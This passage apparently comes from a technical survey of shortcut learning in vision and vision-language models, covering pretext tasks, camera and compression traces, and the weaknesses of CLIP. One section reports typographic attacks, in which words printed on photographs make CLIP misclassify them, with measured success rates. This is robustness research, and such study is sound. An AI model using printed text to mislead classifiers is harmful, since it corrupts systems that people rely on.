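They also expected that if the patches touched, the network could use a line or texture running across the border to tell how the patches fit together, so they left a gap of 48 pixels, half the width of a patch. A long line could still cross the gap, so they also shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels in each direction. Mundhenk, Ho and Chen (2017), in *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning*, doubted that the random shifts help much, because this kind of network can match simple patterns wherever they fall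 in a patch. When they instead shifted all the patches of an image by the same amount, accuracy on three later tasks rose by 0.4 points on average.

On new photographs, Doersch and colleagues' network chose the right position 38.4% of the time, about as often as people do. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Accuracy was almost the same inside objects, at 39.2%, although the researchers had thought the task might be easier there. It was higher for cars, at 45.6%. The network seems to have learned about the layout of whole scenes as well as about objects.

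### Colour fringes

They found the shortcut that surprised them when they used the network to search for similar patches. Some searches returned patches from the same position in other photographs, whatever those patches showed. The cause was chromatic aberration. A lens bends light of different colours by slightly different amounts, so the red, green and blue parts of an image do not line up exactly. In some cameras the green part is slightly smaller than the other two, so the colours coincide at the centre of the photograph but separate towards the edges, leaving thin green and magenta fringes along sharp outlines.

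The direction of the drift shows which side of the centre a patch lies on, and the size of the drift shows roughly how far out it is. A network that detects this in each patch can compare the two positions and get the answer without recognising anything in the picture. The gap between the patches and the random shifts don't prevent this, because the cue is inside each patch. Iashin and colleagues' synchronisation network could do the same with two clip times.

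To test this explanation, Doersch and colleagues trained another network to predict where in a photograph a single patch came from. It was not very accurate overall. On the 10% of images where it did best, its error was .255, compared with .371 for always guessing the centre. They then removed the difference between green and magenta from every pixel. If $p$ is a pixel's red, green and blue values, the new pixel is

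$$p' = p - \frac{a \cdot p}{a \cdot a}\,a, \qquad a = (-1,\ 2,\ -1)$$

which makes green equal to the average of red and blue. The error on the best 10% of images rose to .321. Picking out the best images makes any predictor look better than chance, so the rise from .255 to .321 is better evidence of the fringes' effect than the comparison with .371.

Van Hoorick and Vondrick (2020) later measured the cue on purpose in *Dissecting Image Crops*, because it can reveal whether someone has cropped a news photograph. Their network assigned patches from Flickr photographs to the right cell of a 4-by-4 grid about 21% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. It did best on detailed patches with visible fringes and worst on blurry photographs from high-end cameras. Exaggerating the green fringes in the test photographs made it considerably more accurate, as did exaggerating vignetting, the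 slight darkening towards the edges that many lenses cause.

Doersch and colleagues tried two remedies in training. One was the colour projection above, and the other was colour dropping, which replaces two of the three colours in each patch with faint noise. They then trained the network further, with labels, to find 20 kinds of objects in photographs. The usual score for this is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. The network scored 39.8 without the pretext task, 45.7 with the task and projection, and 46.3 with the task and colour dropping. A similar network that had first learned ImageNet's labels scored 54.2, so training on patches gave a little under half the benefit of the labels. It helped as much as the labels in estimating which way surfaces face in indoor scenes, where the average error was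 33.2 degrees, compared with 33.3 with ImageNet's labels and 38.6 with no earlier training.

Mundhenk and colleagues pointed out that dropping colours makes it harder for a network to learn colour patterns, which matter for telling bird species apart, because the network is never shown two colours together. They instead kept the brightness of each pixel sharp and blurred only its colour. People hardly notice the change, but it smears out the fringes. Accuracy at recognising bird species rose from 62.3% to 64.3%, and at recognising car models from 79.9% to 80.8%. They also turned some photographs upside down and had the network identify the orientation along with the arrangement of the patches. A fringe that indicates the upper left in an upright photograph indicates the lower right in an inverted one, so a network relying on fringes alone would be wrong half the time. This added another 1.6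 points on average across three tests, though some of that may come from the extra task rather than from weakening the shortcut.

### Jigsaw puzzles

Noroozi and Favaro (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, extended the task from two patches to nine. They divided part of a photograph into a 3-by-3 grid, cut a tile from each cell and shuffled the tiles. From the 362,880 possible arrangements, they chose up to 1,000 that differed strongly from one another, and the network predicted which one they had used. The relative position of two tiles can be ambiguous, for example when both show plain sky, but seeing all nine usually resolves the ambiguity.

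They listed four shortcuts:

- **Fixed positions.** If the network sees only one puzzle per photograph, it can learn to link each tile with a place in the puzzle. They made an average of 69 puzzles from each photograph.
- **Brightness and contrast.** Neighbouring tiles tend to be similar in both, so they gave every tile the same average and spread of pixel values.
- **Continuing edges.** They cut each tile from a random place inside a larger cell, which left gaps.
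- **Chromatic aberration.** They used greyscale for 30% of the training images and shifted the colours of the others against each other by up to 2 pixels.

To see what the remedies contributed, they left out one at a time, using 100 arrangements.

| Remedy left out | Puzzles solved | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 52.6 |
| Gap between tiles | 98% | 47.7 |
| Equal brightness and contrast | 90% | 43.5 |
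| Colour shifts | 89% | 51.1 |

Each shortcut made the network better at puzzles and worse at detecting objects, but the gain in puzzle accuracy was a poor predictor of the loss in detection. Removing the gap raised puzzle accuracy by ten points and lowered detection by 4.9 points. Leaving brightness and contrast unchanged raised puzzle accuracy by only two points and lowered detection by 9.1. Chromatic aberration, the most famous of the four shortcuts, reduced detection the least of the three in the table.

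Training on a very easy puzzle works poorly even with all the remedies in place. With only six possible arrangements, the network solved 99% of puzzles and scored 49.7 in detection. With 1,000 arrangements, it solved 71% and scored 53.2, compared with 56.8 for a network first trained on ImageNet's labels.

More recently, *Jigsaw-R1* (2025) and *Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs* (2025) use jigsaw puzzles in reinforcement learning for language models that also take in images. The solution to each puzzle is already known, so a program can check the model's answer and assign the reward without a human label.

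### A network that removes shortcuts

In all these cases researchers had to think of a shortcut before they could block it. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, automated the search. They placed a second network, which they called a lens, between the photograph and the network learning the pretext task. The lens makes small changes to the photograph. Its training objective, in the simpler of two versions, is

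$$L_{\text{lens}} = -L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{rec}}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the other network's loss on the changed photograph and $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the squared difference between the original pixels and the changed ones. Minimising this makes the task as hard as possible while altering the photograph as little as possible. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance, and a smaller value allows larger changes. The method rests on the assumption that the cues a network learns to use first are also the easiest ones for an opponent to remove.

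Minderer and colleagues first tested this with an artificial shortcut. The pretext task was to predict whether a small photograph had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. They shifted the colours of every photograph so that the colour fringes revealed the rotation. A simple classifier trained on the network's features sorted photographs into ten classes with 19.3% accuracy, compared with 81.8% without the shortcut. With the lens, accuracy rose to 73.5%. The artificial shortcut was far more damaging than natural chromatic aberration, probably because it was present in every image and always indicated the correct answer.

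The gains were smaller on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but they were in addition to those from the remedies earlier researchers had designed by hand. Accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs rose from 46.6% to 48.6% for the rotation task, from 40.2% to 42.1% for predicting a patch's position, and from 37.2% to 40.9% for jigsaw puzzles.

Comparing the photographs before and after shows what the lens removed. For the position task, it mostly changed colour fringes along sharp edges. For jigsaw puzzles, it changed colours more diffusely towards the borders of the image, which suggests that the network had been matching colours from tile to tile. For the rotation task, it hid text and watermarks, but also the eyes and noses of dogs. A dog's face makes it easy to tell which way is up, but it also helps in recognising dogs. Minderer and colleagues concluded that one cannot know in advance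 whether removing a cue is safe, since a later task may depend on it. Their final classifiers therefore used features from both the original and the changed photograph.

When applied to SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches two altered copies of the same photograph, the lens lowered accuracy on ImageNet at every setting tried. Here it mainly blurred details and weakened colours, changes that SimCLR's designers had already included in the way they altered the copies. Even so, the average score on 19 other tasks rose from 48.8 to 51.5.

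### Cameras in the embeddings of labelled and captioned images

Designers of self-supervised tasks came to routinely use augmentations, which are random changes to training images, such as blurring or colour shifts. Training with labels or captions seemed to need them less, because labels and captions describe the content directly and the colour fringes have no obvious connection with it.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 encoders for traces of how a photograph was taken and stored. Some encoders were trained on ImageNet's labels, some by self-supervision, and others, such as CLIP, by matching Web images with captions. A simple classifier used only an image's embedding to predict how the image had been taken or stored. With the best caption-trained encoders, it picked the correct JPEG compression setting out of six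 more than 80% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing, even though people can often see no difference between the images. Self-supervised encoders generally revealed the least.

Identifying the camera was harder to test, because people use different cameras for different subjects. Ramos and colleagues therefore covered the central 95% of each photograph to hide most of its content. The classifier still identified the right manufacturer out of nine more than 20% of the time with every caption-trained encoder, and more than 30% of the time with some, compared with 11% for guessing.

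These traces can outweigh the content. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find its partner in a collection. Some encoders almost always succeeded when all the other photographs in the collection came from the partner's type of camera. When the others came from the same type of camera as the query, the success rate of such an encoder could drop below 85%, because it sometimes chose a photograph of something else taken with that type of camera.

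They suspected that augmentations explained why self-supervised encoders did better. When they trained a CLIP-type model with colour changes, greyscale and blur, its embeddings revealed much less about compression and resizing, and somewhat less about the camera. This can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP, another caption-trained model, reveals relatively little about JPEG settings despite being trained without heavy augmentations.

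### Setting the strength of the link

That did not explain why training on labels or captions would teach a model about cameras. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, argue that what people photograph is correlated with how they photograph it. LAION is a collection of billions of captioned Web images, and about 40 million in the part they studied still include their camera settings. Photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and exposure times differ between birds and kitchens, so traces of the lens can help a model predict the caption.

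Cramér's V measures the association between JPEG settings and classes, from 0 for none to 1 for the strongest possible. It was 0.047 in the standard version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Both values are low, but models trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to the traces. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone proves little.

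Stojnić and colleagues therefore set the strength of the link between compression and content themselves. They defined 22 JPEG settings and assigned one at random to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each training image received its class's setting with probability $p$ and otherwise a random one. At $p = 0$, compression is unrelated to content. At $p = 1$, every image has its class's setting, so the setting alone narrows the 1,000 possible classes to about 45 and cuts the loss from guessing by nearly half.

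They trained a separate network at each of several strengths. The embeddings of the network trained at $p = 0$ revealed almost nothing about JPEG settings, less than those of a network trained on the original ImageNet. As $p$ rose, the embeddings revealed more about JPEG settings, and also about resizing, aperture and the camera's manufacturer, although the experiment had linked only compression to content. The networks had apparently become better at detecting faint pixel patterns in general.

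On the original test images, weak links made no noticeable difference to accuracy, but strong links clearly lowered it. On test images compressed according to the same rule as the training images, accuracy rose with $p$, so a held-out test from the same source would have ranked the networks in the wrong order. In a network trained on the original ImageNet, information about JPEG settings built up in the early layers and faded in the later ones, whereas in a network trained with a strong link it kept increasing up to the last layer.

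For captions, Stojnić and colleagues sorted the LAION images into 6,238 topics and drew three sets of 6.4 million images each. The association between topic and camera settings was 0.166 in the first set, 0.255 in the second, which reflected the natural mixture, and 0.396 in the third. They trained CLIP-type models on each set. When the association was stronger, the type of camera interfered more with finding the right picture, and the models were worse at classifying ImageNet photographs. How much the embeddings revealed about the camera followed a less clear pattern. These associations came from the way people had taken photographs, so the result is closer to ordinary training than the one with artificial compression.

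### Reducing the sensitivity

The most effective augmentation in their tests combined colour changes, blur and greyscale. For encoders that have already been trained, Stojnić and colleagues added a single layer that transforms the embedding. A classifier is trained to predict the JPEG setting from the transformed embedding. The layer is then trained to make the classifier's predictions as uncertain as possible, to push apart the embeddings of images with the same setting, and to keep each embedding close to the original. These two steps alternate for ten rounds. The training is adversarial, as it was with the lens, but it changes the embedding instead of the photograph, and someone has to choose which trace to remove. No one has to label the trace by hand, because a program can recompress the images and record the settings.

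The table gives results for a network trained on the original ImageNet. The effect of compression is the difference in classification accuracy between the case where images of the right class share the test image's compression and the case where images of other classes do. The effect of camera type is the corresponding difference in the search for paired photographs.

| Remedy | JPEG setting identified | Manufacturer identified | Effect of compression | Effect of camera type | ImageNet accuracy |
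|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 37.3% | 23.8% | 2.7 points | 3.5 points | 78.2% |
| Augmentations | 30.7% | 21.4% | 1.4 points | 1.6 points | 77.3% |
| Added layer | 31.2% | 19.4% | 0.8 points | 2.3 points | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 18.9% | 0.3 points | 1.6 points | 76.5% |

The layer learned only from JPEG settings but also made the manufacturer harder to identify, whereas in earlier work removing one shortcut strengthened others. Neither remedy removes the traces entirely, since accuracy stays above the 16.7% that guessing would give for the JPEG setting and the 11.1% for the manufacturer. Both also lowered this network's accuracy on ordinary photographs, by up to 1.7 points. On the widely used encoders that Stojnić and colleagues tested, the added layer left accuracy unchanged or improved it slightly.

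The benefit is larger under distribution shift. With the augmentations, accuracy on ImageNet classes drawn as sketches rose from 26.4% to 30.0%, and on paintings, cartoons and other renditions from 34.5% to 37.7%. The added layer also helped many existing encoders on such tests, especially the most sensitive ones, but it sometimes hurt less sensitive encoders, such as the self-supervised DINOv2.

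Sensitivity to pixel traces can also help detect generated images. Stojnić and colleagues used their networks to tell real photographs from generated ones by comparing each image with its nearest neighbour among known examples. The network trained on the original ImageNet averaged 57.3% across 19 test sets, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Networks trained on data with strong links between compression and content did noticeably better. This may partly explain why CLIP's embeddings are good at exposing generated images, and it means that a remedy for the shortcut could make an encoder worse at detecting them. A network trained only on pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same JPEG setting, was about as sensitive to compression and resizing as one trained on real photographs. The generator had apparently learned to reproduce the marks of cameras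 and compression along with the objects.

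## Web images and their captions

A photograph on the web often comes with text, such as a caption, a title or a product description. Researchers train models on captions because most of them describe what is in the picture, but traces of the camera can also help a model match photographs to their text.

### How CLIP learns and classifies

OpenAI's CLIP is the best-known model of this kind. Radford, Kim and colleagues describe it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). To build its training set, they compiled 500,000 search terms, starting with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. They collected up to 20,000 images with accompanying text for each term, for a total of 400 million pairs.

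CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, both trained from random weights. Training uses the contrastive loss in both directions, on batches of 32,768 pairs. For each image, the model has to pick out the right text from the 32,768 in the batch, so guessing gives a loss of ln 32,768, about 10.4.

Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption. This is hard because people write very different things about similar pictures. A network that predicted only which words occurred, not their order, learned to recognise ImageNet's classes three times as fast. Training the network to match images with captions instead made learning another four times as fast.

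CLIP can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. For each class, the text encoder embeds a sentence such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP chooses the class whose embedding is most similar to that of the image. Someone who wants different classes only has to write different sentences. On ImageNet, CLIP was as accurate as the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs, although CLIP had used none of them. An earlier zero-shot system had reached 11.5% accuracy on ImageNet.

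L3-Net, which learned from sound, reached 32.3% on ImageNet, and only after researchers trained a classifier on its features with ImageNet's labels. The comparison isn't fair, since L3-Net was a much smaller network and learned from 400,000 clips, but captions do have advantages over sound. A soundtrack reveals little about things that make no noise, and some of its sounds come from outside the frame. A caption can mention a silent object, its colour, its breed or the city it is in, and it also supplies the names of things.

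These advantages come from the people who wrote the captions, who had already decided what was worth mentioning and what to call it. Captions are still natural signals, because their writers were writing for readers rather than for a training set. But a model trained on them depends on human judgement. Researchers have never agreed on what to call this kind of training. Radford and colleagues list earlier papers that described much the same approach as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised.

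Much of the text that accompanies web images is useless for training because nobody wrote it for that purpose. Radford and colleagues considered using a public collection of 100 million photographs, but many of the titles were file names such as "20160716_113957.JPG", and some descriptions listed exposure settings. They kept only the photographs with a title or description in ordinary English, which left 15 million.

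Training on images and text is still the usual way to make a general-purpose image encoder, and Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) call it a dominant paradigm in *When Does Sharing Work?*. They started from SigLIP 2, a newer encoder with the same kind of loss as PE-AV, and trained it further on images, video and sound, each paired with text. The resulting network handles all of them with one set of weights and is competitive on 16 benchmarks. Many chat models also use encoders of this type for visual input, so the encoders' weaknesses can affect systems that seem to have little to do with matching captions.

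### Written words that override the picture

Alec Radford noticed early on that CLIP was learning to read. Goh, Olah and colleagues then examined individual units in CLIP's image encoder in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). One unit responded to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to an image of the word "spider". Another responded to piggy banks, dollar signs and the words "price" and "cheap".

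If a written word activates the same unit as the object, writing the word might be enough to change the classification. Goh and colleagues first tried this by putting misleading labels on everyday items, and it often worked. To measure the effect, they printed text at the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted an attempt as successful when CLIP's most likely class changed to the intended one.

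| Text added | Class aimed for | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The text changed only 7 to 8% of the pixels. "Meow" and "$$$" are not the names of the classes they produced, so CLIP had linked the text to related things rather than just comparing letters. In a separate example, CLIP gave a photograph of a meerkat covered with the word "iPod" a 95.5% probability of being an iPod and 0.2% of being a meerkat. The test forced a choice between ImageNet's 1,000 classes, none of which fits a meerkat with a word printed all over it, but the animal was in full view and hardly affected the answer.

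Reading the text in an image can be very useful for matching the image to its caption. For example, if a photograph shows a book's title and its caption is the only one in the batch that contains that title, a model that reads the title can find the right caption among 32,768 without knowing what a book looks like. This can reduce the loss for that pair from 10.4 to nearly zero.

*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this opportunity arises by running a text-recognition program on almost two billion images from LAION, the dataset behind many open versions of CLIP. The program found text in 54.6% of the images. In a third of all image-caption pairs, at least one word of the caption also appeared in the image. Overall, 15% of caption words appeared exactly in the image, or about 30% when near matches were counted.

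Part of the reason is that LAION's makers used OpenAI's CLIP to choose the pairs, discarding any with a similarity below 0.28. When Lin and colleagues erased the text from images that contained it and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels, the average similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing similar patches at random places lowered it only to 0.326, so losing the words mattered much more than the damage to the picture. A CLIP model that gives higher scores to pairs with matching text therefore selects more of them to train the next one. In another dataset, filtered by rules instead of CLIP, only 6% of caption words appeared exactly in the image. OpenCLIP, an open version trained on LAION, also responded more strongly to printed words than OpenAI's model did.

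To see how such captions affect a model, Lin and colleagues trained identical networks on different selections of three million LAION pairs, then tested their zero-shot classification on ImageNet.

| Images and captions used for training | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 20.4% |
| No text in the image | 22.8% |
| Text in the image, none of it in the caption | 19.3% |
| At least 30% of the caption's words in the image | 3.1% |
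| All of the caption's words in the image | 1.2% |

Text in the image did little harm unless the caption repeated it, which let the network match the pair by reading the text. The last two selections probably also contain many posters, book covers and slides, from which the network can learn less about animals and objects, so the shortcut may not account for all of the loss.

Leaving out images with text can make a model less accurate. Lin and colleagues trained a full-size CLIP on 107 million LAION pairs whose images had no detected text. Its similarity scores between images of printed words and the words themselves averaged 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's model. But its accuracy on ImageNet was only 52.6%, while OpenAI's model, trained on almost four times as many pairs, reached 63.3%.

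Reading text in images can be a shortcut when the goal is to recognise animals, but it is a necessary skill for reading street signs. Lin and colleagues also trained BLIP, a model that can answer questions about images, separately on three million pairs whose images contained text and three million whose images did not. On questions that required reading text in a photograph, it got 19.1% right after training on images with text and 13.7% after training on images without. On ordinary questions about photographs, it got 68.9% and 71.2% right, respectively.

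The weakness has lasted. *From What to How* (2025) searched several versions of CLIP for internal features that contributed more than expected to confident classifications. The researchers inspected these features by hand and listed more than 220 failures of four kinds: text in the image, ambiguous words such as "crane", compound names such as "Egyptian cat", and spurious visual correlations. Larger models did better, and more detailed class descriptions helped, especially with text in the image. But CLIP was still significantly worse than linear classifiers at handling text and ambiguous words.

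### Animals against unusual backgrounds

A caption that reads "polar bear on the ice" rewards a model for recognising ice as well as the bear. Wang, Lin and colleagues built a dataset, CounterAnimal, to test how much this affects CLIP in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024). They downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. They removed unclear photographs and labelled the background of the others by hand, for example as snow, grass or water.

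They then classified all the photographs with a small CLIP model trained on LAION. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy for it differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. Photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the easy group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the hard group. This left 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% in trees.

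This model was bound to show large differences because Wang and colleagues had picked the photographs based on its errors, so the test is more informative for the other models. The table includes three types of network: ViT-B/16, the larger ViT-L/14, and ConvNeXt-S, which has a different design. "Filtered" captions come from datasets whose makers selected the image-caption pairs strictly for quality.

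| Network | Training | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION captions | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's captions | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | filtered captions (DFN) | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | filtered captions (DataComp) | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ConvNeXt-S | ImageNet labels | 88.3% | 80.0% | 8.3 |

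Every version of CLIP that Wang and colleagues tested did 9 to 30 points worse on the hard group. Larger networks and better-filtered data reduced the drop, but more data alone did not reliably reduce it. The drop was also smaller for networks trained on ImageNet's labels. Wang and colleagues conclude that these networks are more robust than CLIP to the spurious correlations in their dataset.

The dataset is biased against CLIP by design. Photographs that one version of CLIP gets wrong are likely to be hard for other versions too, but less hard for a network trained differently. The fairest comparisons in the table are between models that do equally well on the easy group. The drops for the two versions of ViT-B/16 that scored 85.0% differed by 4.4 points, and those for the last two networks differed by about one point. The way the photographs were selected could account for differences of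 this size.

It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from the background, since a vulture in a tree may be partly hidden or sitting in an unusual pose. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) measures which parts of an image CLIP relies on, and finds that sorting photographs by accuracy is not enough to diagnose sensitivity to backgrounds. Even a high score doesn't prove that the model relied on the animal. The researchers therefore built a new dataset of controlled variants to test for background sensitivity and compared 18 versions of CLIP on it.

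An older test avoids both problems because it shows the same birds against different backgrounds, and nobody chose the images based on CLIP's mistakes. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds as waterbirds when the background was water and 70.1% when it was land. For landbirds, the figures were 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. So backgrounds do affect CLIP's decisions, though CounterAnimal can't show exactly how much.

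Wang and colleagues also tested two early chat models that connect a language model to a CLIP-type image encoder, and the effect remained. When choosing from 20 animal names, MiniGPT-4 fell from 48.0% accuracy on the easy group to 39.7% on the hard one, and LLaVA-1.5 fell from 40.1% to 30.1%. These drops are large relative to the models' low accuracy on the easy group; LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell by a quarter.

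### Whether captions make a model more robust

Contrary to what CounterAnimal suggests, Radford and colleagues had found zero-shot CLIP much more robust than networks trained on ImageNet's labels. They compared models that were equally accurate on the original photographs, testing them on altered versions of ImageNet such as sketches and cartoons of its classes. Perhaps a model trained on captions learns what a dog is, rather than only what dogs look like in one fixed set of labelled photographs.

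Another explanation is that CLIP's training data already included many sketches and cartoons from the web, so the tests involved less distribution shift than they seemed to. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing images from a set of 200 million LAION pairs until the rest resembled the test images no more closely than ImageNet's training photographs do. A CLIP model trained on the remaining pairs lost 11% of its accuracy on sketches and 6% on cartoons and other renditions. These were the largest losses across the six tests, so close resemblance explains only a small part of CLIP's performance.

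The two results are compatible because each kind of model looks better on tests built around the other's weaknesses. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers usually designed the earlier tests around the weaknesses of networks trained on ImageNet, while CounterAnimal is built around those of CLIP. The 2025 search for CLIP's failures included 50 distractors known from ImageNet and others found in CLIP itself, and CLIP was more robust to these spurious visual correlations than linear classifiers. Caption training seems to help against many shifts, but it does not protect against all of them.

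Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that the matching objective gives no protection of its own. Suppose there are two kinds of animal, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and two kinds of background, $a = 1$ and $a = -1$. Each image and its caption share two features, one from the animal and one from the background:

$$z_{\text{animal}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y,\ \sigma^2), \qquad z_{\text{background}} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu a,\ s^2)$$

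The background matches the animal ($a = y$) with a probability $p$ close to 1. The background feature is also larger and less noisy than the animal feature, with $\mu \geq (\sigma^2 + 2)/2$ and $s < \sigma$. For simple linear encoders trained on enough such pairs, the error on images where the background does not match is at least about

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma^2 + 2 - 2\mu p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2)^2\sigma^2 + (2\mu p - 1)^2 s^2}}\right)$$

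where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. With $\sigma = 1$, $\mu = 2$, $s = 0.5$ and $p$ almost 1, the fraction is about −0.4 and the error is at least 66%. A classifier that used only the animal feature would be wrong 16% of the time, whatever the background.

The assumptions strongly favour the background, so the result shows what can happen rather than what usually happens. It also doesn't show that training on labels would be any better. Wang and colleagues compared the two directly on images of nine kinds of object, each of which had its own background colour in 80% of the training images. They trained CLIP further on these images, either by matching them to captions or with ordinary training on labels. When they changed the colours, the model trained on captions was no more robust than the one trained on labels, even if the captions had mentioned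 the background colour. This suggests that CLIP's robustness comes from the variety of its training data and not from the contrastive loss.

### The order of the words

"The horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" contain the same words in a different order. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested whether CLIP and three other models could tell such captions apart. A bag of words is a list of the words in a text without their order.

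One test paired each of 23,937 images with a correct caption and one in which two objects had changed places, so that the grass was eating the horse instead of the horse eating the grass. Another used 28,748 images and swapped the properties of two objects, so that "the crouched cat and the open door" became "the open cat and the crouched door". Guessing would be right 50% of the time in both tests. CLIP chose the correct caption for 63% of the object swaps and 62% of the property swaps. BLIP reached 88% on property swaps but was close to 50% on object swaps involving verbs, and it gave the caption with the grass eating the horse a probability of 81%.

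In a third test, the models had to pick the original caption from five versions, four of which had their words rearranged. CLIP chose correctly 46% of the time on the COCO set of photographs and 59% of the time on the Flickr30k set. Guessing would give 20%. CLIP is therefore somewhat sensitive to word order, but a person would hardly ever fail this test.

These models did well on the usual benchmarks, which test whether a model can find the right caption in a large collection. To find out why, Yuksekgonul and colleagues scrambled the words of every caption in the collection. On COCO, the share of searches in which the model ranked a correct caption first fell from 50.3% to 34.1% for CLIP and from 81.4% to 69.0% for BLIP. CLIP lost about a third of its successes, which is too much to call marginal, as the researchers do. Still, guessing would succeed in only about one search in 5,000, so most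 of the performance that the benchmark measures doesn't depend on word order. When the researchers instead cut each photograph into nine squares and shuffled them, CLIP still succeeded in 28.4% of searches.

The cause is that training compares the right caption with random wrong ones. A batch of 32,768 random captions may contain several about horses, but it will almost never contain one with the same words in a different order. A model that recognises the horse and the grass can reject nearly all the others, so learning which one is eating the other reduces the loss very little. PE-AV had trouble finding the right moment in a video for a similar reason.

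If that is the cause, adding the missing wrong answers should help. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further on COCO, giving each image an extra, wrong caption made by a program that swapped nouns, adjectives or other phrases. They also put very similar images in the same batch. The resulting model, NegCLIP, lost little or no performance on ordinary classification and search.

| Test | CLIP | NegCLIP |
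|---|---|---|
| Objects swapped | 63% | 81% |
| Properties swapped | 62% | 71% |
| Words rearranged, COCO | 46% | 86% |
| Words rearranged, Flickr30k | 59% | 91% |

The gains are large but may overstate the model's understanding, because the tests rearrange captions in much the same way as the training did. Many rearranged captions are also odd regardless of the image, so a text encoder could learn to give odd sentences a low score without comparing them with the image. The smallest gain was in matching properties to objects.

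The problem with "Egyptian cat" in the 2025 search seems related, since a model that treats the name as two separate words may match it to an image of something else from Egypt. The language model in a chat model can distinguish the two sentences about the horse, but if the image encoder has not recorded which animal or object is doing what, the language model has to rely on what is plausible.

### Numbers planted in images and captions

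In all of these findings, the shortcut was already in the data, mixed with everything else that images and captions share. Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) added their own shortcut in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* so that they could control and remove it.

One experiment used Flickr30k and COCO, in which every image has five captions. The researchers gave each image a unique number, which they drew across the top of the picture and added to the end of each of its captions. A caption about a baseball player at bat, for example, ended in "1 0 1 9 9 2". The number has nothing to do with baseball, and the rest of the image and caption stayed the same. A model that learned everything useful in the pair would also learn the number, without losing any of the other information.

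Bleeker and colleagues used the contrastive loss to train OpenAI's CLIP further on the new data and to train VSE++, a much smaller model, from scratch. They tested both models on finding captions for images and images for captions, then added up six percentage success rates, for a maximum score of 600.

When the test images and captions also had numbers, both models scored a perfect 600. Without numbers in the test, VSE++ scored 3.4 on Flickr30k. Guessing among the 1,000 test images and their captions would give about 3.2, so it had learned nothing but the numbers. CLIP dropped to 436, compared with 544 after the same training without numbers. On COCO it dropped from 448 to 149. CLIP's scores on both datasets were lower than before the extra training, so it had lost some of its earlier ability to match images with captions.

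Bleeker and colleagues also tested whether the digits did harm by covering part of the image or confusing the text encoder. They trained models with numbers only in the images or only in the captions, so the numbers could not help with matching. CLIP's scores did not fall, and those of VSE++ fell only slightly, and only when the numbers were in the captions, so the harm came from the link between the numbers in the images and those in the captions.

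They also varied how precisely the number identified a pair, by drawing each pair's number at random from about $2^n$ values instead of making it unique. At $n = 0$, every pair had the same number, and CLIP's scores did not change. As $n$ rose, scores went up on tests with numbers and down on tests without them. This fits the earlier example of the recording devices. As the range grows, fewer candidates share the same number, so the model has fewer to tell apart by what the picture shows, until almost none remain.

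Bleeker and colleagues go further and conclude that contrastive training can never capture everything that several captions mention about one image. If one caption mentions a red car and another the street it is on, they argue, each training step suppresses whatever the current caption leaves out. Their proof assumes that the encoder keeps only information that is also in the current caption, but Wen and colleagues pointed out that the loss does not require this. The experiment shows only that a model can neglect useful information when something easier is enough.

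They tried two remedies. In latent target decoding, an extra network has to reconstruct the caption's meaning from its embedding, by predicting the embedding that Sentence-BERT, an existing language model, gives the same caption. A caption encoder that recorded only the number would fail at this. The other remedy, implicit feature modification, alters the similarity scores during training to make the features the model currently relies on less useful, with the aim of making it learn others.

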